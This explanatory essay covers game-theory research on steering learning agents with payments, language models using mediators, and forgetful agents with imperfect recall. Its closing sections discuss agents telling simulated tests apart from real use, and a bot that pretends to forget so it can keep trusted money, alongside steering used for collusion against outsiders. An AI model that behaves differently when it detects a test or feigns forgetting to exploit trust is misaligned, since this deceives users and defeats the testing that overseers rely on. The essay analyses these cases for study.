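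The mediator wants a large α to make hare rare and a small α to save money. Setting α = T^(−1/4) balances the two. Hare then takes up at most a fraction T^(−1/4) of the rounds, and the average payment to each hunter per round is at most T^(−1/4) for the bonus plus half of T^(−1/4) for the compensation. With 10,000 rounds, that means at most 10% hare and an average payment of at most 0.15. With 100 million rounds, the limits fall to 1% and 0.015. The total payment to each hunter still grows, from at most 1,500 to at most 1.5 million.

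The mediator steers the hunters mainly by promising compensation that it rarely has to pay. The compensation removes the risk of hunting stag alone, and once both hunters choose stag, the mediator owes only the bonus. Monderer and Tennenholtz used the same idea in 2004 for players who choose dominant strategies. Zhang and colleagues' general rule for one-shot games sets the compensation at 1, which is enough for any game whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

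Steering can move players from a bad equilibrium to a good one, but it works only if the target is an equilibrium. In a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma where each player gets 2 for mutual cooperation and a lone defector gets 3, a player facing a cooperator always gains 1 by defecting. To sustain cooperation, the mediator would have to pay each cooperator at least 1 every time the game is played, forever.

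### What steering requires

Steering fails if the mediator has a fixed total budget, however large. Learners can stay in the bad equilibrium until the mediator offers enough to break it, then collect the money and go back once the offers stop. Zhang and colleagues construct a game in which the learners' regret stays low throughout and each such episode costs the mediator more than 1/2, so a budget of B pays for at most 2B episodes.

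In extensive-form games, a mediator that sees each player's full strategy, including what the player would have done in situations that never arose, can steer the players to a good outcome with payments capped at a constant per round. If the mediator sees only the moves the players actually made, no constant cap works for all games.

The proof uses a stag hunt with n players. With probability n/(n + 1), one randomly picked player chooses alone and gets 1/2 for hare or nothing for stag. Otherwise the players choose in turn, starting with a random one. If everyone picks stag, each player gets 1, but as soon as someone picks hare, the game ends and everyone gets nothing. Everyone picking stag is the best equilibrium, and everyone picking hare is another.

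To break the hare equilibrium, the mediator must make stag attractive to some player while the others still pick hare. It could pay players for choosing stag when they are alone, but it would have to keep paying after everyone had switched. Its only other chance to pay is when a player begins the sequence with stag and the next player picks hare. For any given player, this happens n times less often than choosing alone, so the payment has to be about n/2 to outweigh the 1/2 from hare. With 100 players, that is 50 times the highest payoff in the game. Zhang and colleagues show that steering becomes possible again if the cap on payments can grow in proportion to T^(1/8), where T is the number of rounds.

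Some targets require advice as well as payments. Suppose two players each gain 1 if they choose the same action and lose 1 if they don't, and the mediator wants the equilibrium in which both choose at random. With payments alone, the players can settle on matching unless the mediator offers a large reward for mismatches, and if it does, they can keep collecting that reward.

Private recommendations, as in a correlated equilibrium, remove this obstacle. The mediator can reward "follow the advice" as a single fixed strategy, just as it rewards "hunt stag". This extends steering to a broad class of equilibria that includes every correlated equilibrium. For example, it could move two drivers from "A dares, B swerves" to the lottery that gives each 5.25. The mediator's draw also links the players' actions within a round, so their play no longer has to be a mixture of T independent pairs, the form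 for which the welfare problem is hard.

The table gives the rates at which both the average payment and the distance from the target shrink, if regret grows like √T.

| What the mediator sees | Target fixed in advance | Best equilibrium computed during play |
|---|---|---|
| Full strategies, or any one-shot game | T^(−1/4) | T^(−1/6) |
| Only the moves made in an extensive-form game | T^(−1/8) | Unknown |

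These differences are large in practice. If every constant that depends on the game is one, reaching 0.1 takes 10,000 rounds at the first rate, a million at T^(−1/6) and 100 million at T^(−1/8). Reaching 0.01 at the slowest rate takes 10¹⁶ rounds.

Steering worked much better in experiments than these bounds suggest. Zhang and colleagues steered learners in four games: three-player Kuhn poker (a very small poker game), a game of smuggling and bribery, a small version of Battleship, and a contest between two drivers for ride requests. All the players used CFR+, a regret-minimising algorithm common in poker research. The mediator saw only the moves made, paid nothing for the first ten rounds, and then adjusted its bonus according to how far play was from the target. It reached the best value of its objective in every game and for every type of equilibrium tested. In most cases, play reached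 the exact equilibrium in a finite number of rounds with a modest constant cap on payments. Higher caps made this faster but cost more.

These learners have proven regret guarantees, which language models lack. The mediator also knew every player's payoffs. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) removes the need to know the payoffs in one-shot games. Its mediator, called the principal, repeatedly lowers the payment on the actions an agent has been choosing and raises it on the others, until the agent has no reason to prefer any action. The principal can then infer the agent's preferences from the payments. For example, if an agent values action A at 0.8 and action B at 0.2, the average payments approach 0.7 for A and 1.3 for B, and the 0.6 gap between the payments equals the difference in value.

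With several agents, the principal does this for one agent at a time and pays the others to keep their actions fixed. The number of rounds is polynomial in the number of joint outcomes, and every method needs at least roughly that many. This is manageable for two agents with ten actions each, which have 100 joint outcomes, but ten such agents have ten billion.

### Do language models use a mediator?

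The best evidence on language models comes from the experiment in which six models could delegate their moves to a different kind of mediator, one whose plan all players can read beforehand. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which Anagnostides did not co-author, reports the experiment in full.

This mediator can solve the Prisoner's Dilemma, which cheap steering can't, because it acts for the players. Suppose it cooperates if both players delegate and defects if only one does. If both delegate, each gets 2. If one delegates and the other defects on its own, the mediator defects too, and the player who didn't delegate gets 1. Delegating is never worse than acting alone, whatever the other player does. But letting a mediator act for the players requires more trust than letting it advise them.

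The models had to design the mediators themselves. Each model proposed a mediator, the players voted on the proposals, and each then decided whether to delegate to the winning mediator. They did this in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a trust game, a public goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma, in which each of two players gains by slightly undercutting the other. The prompts told each model to maximise its own points.

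The weaker models caused most of the trouble. With a mediator available, average payoffs were as follows, where 0 is universal defection and 1 is universal cooperation:

| Model | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 0.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, without reasoning | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | 0.24 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the trust game, 80–89% of the proposed plans made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. The rate was about 22% lower in the other two games. One good plan was often enough, since the players voted on which to use, but GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even then. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as its best option but still randomised to "stay unpredictable". Tewolde and colleagues say contracts did better than mediators because of this failure to delegate.

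They also simulated what would happen if users gradually switched to the models that earned most. Over 1,000 steps, this competition between models raised the average payoff from 0.70 to 1.00 when a mediator was available. With no mechanism, it lowered the average payoff from 0.07 to 0.02, because users abandoned the more cooperative models.

All six models date from 2025 or earlier. Each combination of models, game and mechanism ran only three times, so the averages are more reliable than any single match-up. Universal defection remains an equilibrium in all these games, even with a mediator. The experiment shows that capable models can avoid that equilibrium, but it doesn't test whether payments could steer them out of it.

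### Who chooses the target?

The steering method does not require the target outcome to be good for the players. In the stag hunt, a mediator could pay hare hunters α, plus 1/2 if the partner chose stag. Hare would then earn at least α more than stag, whatever the partner chose. The mediator could therefore move two successful stag hunters to hare for the same small average payment, halving each hunter's income.

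The papers allow for such objectives. In the matching game that shows why advice is necessary, the mediator's stated aim is to minimise the players' welfare. In the poker experiment, Zhang and colleagues steered the players towards the equilibrium that was best for player 1, and since poker only moves money between players, player 1's extra winnings came from the others. The principal in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* maximises its own benefit minus what it pays. Requiring the target to be an equilibrium ensures that no player could do better by deviating alone, but the equilibrium can still be bad for the players.

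A mediator that maximises the players' welfare can still harm other people. Zhang and colleagues mention a variant of the matching game with a third player, who makes no choices and loses 10 whenever the other two match. Matching now gives a total of 1 + 1 − 10 = −8, while random choice gives an average of −5, so in the best equilibrium the first two players fail to coordinate. If the designer leaves the third player out of the model, the same method will steer the other two towards matching.

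A cartel fits this pattern, with its customers as the third player. In their impact statement, Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation may be undesirable when the cooperating agents disregard other agents' interests, as in collusion, and they recommend caution in using their results.

Using steering to organise a cartel would not always be cheap. In the pricing game that Bichler and colleagues simulated, high prices are not an equilibrium of a single round, so an organiser would have to keep paying the sellers not to undercut each other. It might still be willing to do so, since Zhang and colleagues let their principal keep paying indefinitely when it gains more than it pays. A sales platform that earns a commission on every purchase could be in that position.

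## Can an agent that forgets be easier to cooperate with?

Forgetting can make an agent easier to cooperate with in some games. An agent that can't remember whether it is still on trial or already trusted with something valuable has a reason to behave well in both cases, which gives others a reason to deal with it. But forgetting usually makes an agent's decisions worse. It can also destroy cooperation, since two players in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can't punish a defection they don't remember.

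A player has *perfect recall* if, at every decision, it knows which information sets it has passed through and what it did there. Otherwise it has *imperfect recall*. *Absentmindedness* is a form of imperfect recall in which a player can't tell whether it has already been at the same decision.

Engineers can choose what an AI system deletes, whereas people forget unpredictably. In *Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that engineers often have good reasons to make a system delete information. Poker programs discard unimportant details of earlier play to make room for a finer model of the present. A driving assistant may have to judge a driver's skill without storing data about that person. In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde and colleagues add the example of a medical system that looks for blood donors. People may be willing to tell it their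 HIV status only if it deletes what it learns about everyone it turns down.

A team whose members can't communicate also acts like one forgetful player. Suppose two robots follow a joint plan to search different floors of a building but have no radio link. If we treat them as a single player, that player knows what is on the first floor while acting there, but has forgotten it when acting on the second. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) traces this reading to a 1957 paper by Isbell, who had organisations in mind. The reading also fits copies of one program that run without communicating.

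### The absentminded driver

A driver has to pass two motorway exits and take the third to get home. Getting home is worth 10, either of the first two exits is worth 0, and missing all three is worth 1. The driver can't tell the exits apart or remember how many have gone by, so the probability x of continuing must be the same at each. The expected payoff is

U(x) = 10x²(1 − x) + x³ = 10x² − 9x³.

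Always continuing yields 1 and always exiting yields 0. The payoff peaks at about 1.83 when x = 20/27, where its slope, 20x − 27x², is zero. Randomising helps because no fixed action can get the driver home.

Now suppose the driver plans always to exit and reconsiders on reaching an exit, which under that plan must be the first. Under causal decision theory (CDT), changing the action here leaves behaviour at other exits as planned. The driver would pass the first exit and leave at the second, which is also worth 0, so the change gains nothing. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), a change here is evidence of the same change at every exit. Continuing with probability 1/2 at every exit would yield 1.375, so the driver should abandon the plan.

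A strategy is a *CDT equilibrium* if a player can't gain by changing its action on one visit to an information set, and an *EDT equilibrium* if it can't gain by making the same change on every visit to that set. Always exiting is therefore a CDT equilibrium but not an EDT equilibrium.

The CDT calculation weights each exit by the probability of reaching it, which is 1, x and x². Continuing once is then worth

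(10x − 9x²) + x(10 − 9x) + x² = 20x − 17x²,

and exiting once is worth 10x². The difference is exactly the slope of U, so a CDT equilibrium is a point where small changes in the strategy bring no first-order gain. Here, those points are x = 0 and x = 20/27. Only x = 20/27 is an EDT equilibrium.

Every Nash equilibrium is an EDT equilibrium, and every EDT equilibrium is a CDT equilibrium. Tewolde and colleagues credit this result to Oesterheld and Conitzer. For a single player, a Nash equilibrium is an optimal strategy. EDT and CDT equilibria coincide when there is no absentmindedness, but even then they can be bad. A player who chooses left or right twice, forgetting the first choice, might get 2 for choosing right twice, 1 for choosing left twice and nothing for a mixture. Choosing left twice is an equilibrium of both kinds, because changing either choice alone yields nothing, so the player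 is stuck like the two hare hunters.

With several players, there may be no Nash equilibrium. Suppose a penalty taker picks a side, forgets it and picks again, and can score only if the two picks match. If she favours one side, the goalkeeper will cover it. But if she randomises evenly, her picks differ half the time, and she would do better by always picking the same side. By contrast, Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) proved in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* that CDT equilibria always exist.

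### The debate over what the driver should believe

In Piccione and Rubinstein's original version, the road has only two exits, worth 0 and 4, and a motel worth 1 at the end. The best plan is to continue with probability 2/3 at each exit, which yields 4/3 on average. Under that plan, a driver at an exit should put probability 0.6 on its being the first. If the driver now picks a new probability of continuing for this exit and any later one, the best choice is 1/3. The driver therefore wants to change the plan on reaching an exit, even though reaching one was certain from the start.

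*The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997), a reply to critics, sorted the proposed solutions partly by whether a choice at one exit controls choices at later ones. Aumann, Hart and Perry argued that the driver controls only the current action, as CDT now assumes, which makes the original plan stable. Lipman described a driver whose choice also controls choices at later exits but not earlier ones. The only stable plan for this driver is to exit with probability 5/9, which yields about 1.19, less than the original plan.

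The answer also depends on how the driver forms beliefs. In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) pair CDT with "thirding" and EDT with "double halving". The names come from the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters wake a sleeper once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory in between. Thirders count each waking separately, so they say that on waking she should give heads a probability of 1/3, while halvers say 1/2.

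Some combinations of beliefs and decision theory expose an agent to a Dutch book, a series of bets that each look good but together guarantee a loss. Briggs, and later Oesterheld and Conitzer, raised this objection to combining EDT with thirding beliefs. The question is still open, and the forum post *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* defends the combination.

Uncertainty about where you are can also change what CDT recommends. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts a million dollars in an opaque box only if it expects you to leave a second box behind. CDT normally recommends taking both. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) examines the idea that you might be a simulation the predictor is running. In that case, leaving the second box could cause the predictor to fill the opaque one.

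Anagnostides's work on forgetting is his closest to agent foundations, the study of what it means for an agent to be rational. But the two papers he co-wrote on the topic don't defend either decision theory. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* uses CDT equilibria because ordinary optimisation methods can find them, whereas finding the best strategy is NP-hard.

### A bot that earns trust by forgetting

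*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde, Anagnostides, Sandholm and Conitzer, 2024) considers what happens when a forgetful player gains memory. It opens with a game between Alice and an investment bot called Bobble.

Alice has a small amount of money, ε < 1. She can walk away or trust Bobble, starting with a free trial. If Bobble defects in the trial, the game ends and Alice gets compensation. If Bobble cooperates, it receives her money and can either invest the money for her or keep it.

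| What happens | Bobble gets | Alice gets |
|---|---|---|
| Alice walks away | 0 | ε |
| Bobble defects in the trial | 0 | 2ε |
| Bobble cooperates in the trial, then takes the money | 3 | 0 |
| Bobble cooperates both times | 2 | 1 |

Suppose Bobble can't tell whether the trial is over. It must then cooperate with the same probability p at both points, and if Alice trusts it, it expects

2p² + 3p(1 − p) = 3p − p².

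This increases up to p = 1, so Bobble always cooperates. Bobble would gain 1 by defecting if the money is real but lose 2 if this is still the trial. Alice trusts it and gets 1. With perfect recall, Bobble would cooperate in the trial and then take the money. Alice expects this and walks away, leaving Bobble with 0 and herself with ε, so both are worse off than when Bobble forgets.

The cooperative outcome is the only CDT equilibrium of the forgetful game, and therefore also the only EDT and Nash equilibrium, so it doesn't depend on which decision theory Bobble follows. But if running off with the money paid more than 4, Bobble would sometimes defect even without memory. By the same calculation, the limit with n free trials in a row is 2(n + 1), so more trials can deter a larger theft.

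*The Memory Curse* (2026), which Conitzer co-wrote, provides some evidence of a related effect in language models. It reports that expanded recall erodes their cooperative intent. The theorem about Alice and Bobble doesn't predict this in general, because it only shows that such games exist.

### How much is memory worth?

Berker and colleagues define the *value of recall* as a ratio:

value of recall = (player's payoff with perfect recall) / (player's payoff with imperfect recall).

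The value of recall is a player's payoff with perfect recall divided by its payoff when it forgets. Both payoffs must come from the same type of solution, such as the player's best Nash equilibrium. Perfect recall restores only what the player once knew or did. In one of the paper's examples, a player's best payoff is 2/3 when it forgets, 3/2 when it remembers, and 2 when it can also see a chance event that was always hidden. The value of recall is 9/4, because the payoff of 2 depends on information the player never had. For Bobble, the value is 0/2 = 0, and for the driver with three exits it is 10/1.83, or about 5.5.

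A single player who plays optimally can't do worse by remembering more, since it can ignore the extra information. The value of recall is therefore at least 1, and it can exceed 1 only if the game involves absentmindedness or chance events. Without either, the player can fix an action for each information set in advance, so it gains nothing by remembering.

α measures the effect of absentmindedness. For each possible ending, it is the highest probability of the player reaching that ending on purpose, leaving chance events aside. The driver gets home with probability x²(1 − x), which is at most 4/27, so forgetting hurts the driver by at most a factor of 27/4 = 6.75. The actual factor is 5.5.

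The number β measures the effect of chance. It is n for a single chance event with n outcomes and n² for two such events in a row. Suppose chance picks one of n symbols, and a player called Dory must name it twice but forgets it after the first time. She succeeds with probability 1/n, but would always succeed if she remembered the symbol.

When both causes are present, Berker and colleagues prove that

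value of recall ≤ (largest β) / (smallest α).

This holds for every single-player game with the same tree and information sets, whatever the payoffs.

Another of their examples reaches the bound exactly. Lenny must choose left n/2 times in a row and then right n/2 times, but his memory resets after every choice. His best strategy is to toss a coin each time, which succeeds with probability 2⁻ⁿ. With a memory he would always succeed, so the value of recall is 2ⁿ, or 1,024 for ten choices.

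When a team faces an adversary in a zero-sum game, the value of recall also measures how much the team would gain if its members could communicate. But computing it is NP-hard, even for one player, and so is choosing which memories to restore when only a limited number are allowed. A designer therefore has no efficient general method for working out what an agent will lose by forgetting.

### Finding good strategies for forgetful agents

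The driver's payoff is a polynomial in one variable. Larger problems with imperfect recall lead to polynomials in many variables, and any polynomial over a suitable region can arise from such a problem. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* tests how well different algorithms maximise these polynomials. Tewolde and colleagues generated 61 problems of three kinds, with decision trees of between 86 and about 23 million nodes. In simulation problems, a tester tries out an agent before deploying it. Detection problems resemble a game of Battleship in which the player forgets its misses, as a medical system might have to forget unsuitable patients. The third kind consists of random problems.

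They mainly propose using *regret matching*, a learning rule known from poker programs, as a general optimiser. The rule keeps a running total of the regret for each action and chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals. A variant called RM+ resets negative totals to zero after every step. For a forgetful player, the regrets are calculated using the CDT values of changing an action once as payoffs.

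In the driver's problem, RM+ starting from x = 1/2 reaches the optimum, to two decimal places, in six updates. At the start, continuing once is worth 5.75 and exiting once is worth 2.5. Only continuing has positive regret, so x jumps to 1. Exiting then looks much better, and x falls to 0.19. It then rises to 0.38, 0.55, 0.68 and finally 0.74.

The comparison included Gurobi, a commercial solver that is guaranteed to find the best strategy if it finishes, and three gradient methods, which adjust the strategy in the direction that raises the payoff fastest. The "predictive" variants of regret matching estimate the next payoffs from the latest ones.

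| Algorithm | Problems on which it converged | Problems on which it found the best payoff | Average rank for convergence (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 27.9% | 36.1% | 8.00 |
| Gradient descent | 72.1% | 44.3% | 5.08 |
| Optimistic gradient descent | 72.1% | 44.3% | 5.84 |
| AMSGrad | 98.4% | 60.7% | 3.35 |
| Regret matching (RM) | 83.6% | 70.5% | 2.80 |
| RM+ | 90.2% | 70.5% | 2.70 |
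| Predictive RM | 78.7% | 73.8% | 4.24 |
| Predictive RM+ | 80.3% | 70.5% | 3.99 |

AMSGrad, a gradient method that adapts its step sizes, converged more often than RM+ (98.4% against 90.2%), but RM+ ranked better on average and found the best payoff more often. AMSGrad also benefited from tuning, since Tewolde and colleagues tried 27 settings for it on each problem and reported the one that converged fastest. Regret matching has no settings to tune.

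For every method except Gurobi, convergence means reaching an approximate CDT equilibrium, which may not be the best strategy. On a random problem with about 35,000 nodes, Gurobi found a strategy with a value of 1.00 before hitting its time limit, while RM+ settled at 0.92. On a simulation problem with 540,000 nodes, Gurobi reached only 6.41 and RM+ reached 8.54.

Regret matching can also fail completely. One of the paper's counterexamples is the function 16x²(1 − x)², which is 16 times Lenny's payoff for four choices. The best strategy is x = 1/2, but from almost any other starting point, regret matching jumps to always left or always right, where the payoff is zero, and stays there. Gradient methods find the optimum if they start close enough to it.

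According to Tewolde and colleagues, a companion paper with Anagnostides as first author proves that a version of RM+ converges to an approximate CDT equilibrium, while plain regret matching can take exponentially long.

### Does a deployed system really forget?

Testing an AI agent in simulation is informative only if the agent can't tell the test from real use. As Tewolde and colleagues point out, this means the agent must also forget whether it has been through a simulation before. Such tests can catch agents that misbehave and give other agents a reason to behave, as the free trial does for Bobble. As a warning, Tewolde and colleagues cite Volkswagen, whose diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests.

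A deployed system, however, may not really forget. Piccione and Rubinstein explicitly assume that the player has no external memory aid. A real agent may have access to logs or saved notes, and its developer may later train it on records of its own behaviour. It may also work out from its surroundings what it can't remember. If Bobble learns in any of these ways that the trial is over, it loses its reason to cooperate.

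Alice also has to know that Bobble forgets. *Conditional Recall* (2025) models a technology that lets a player choose to forget. Bobble would use it if Alice could check that it had, because her trust would raise its payoff from 0 to 2. But if she can't check, Bobble does better by pretending to forget and taking the money, for a payoff of 3.

Alice can still cooperate if she has some doubt that Bobble forgets. Suppose Bobble secretly remembers with probability r. Alice then expects 1 − r from trusting it and ε from walking away. If ε is 0.1, she should trust Bobble unless r exceeds 90%, because walking away would earn her little. If ε is 0.8, the limit falls to 20%.
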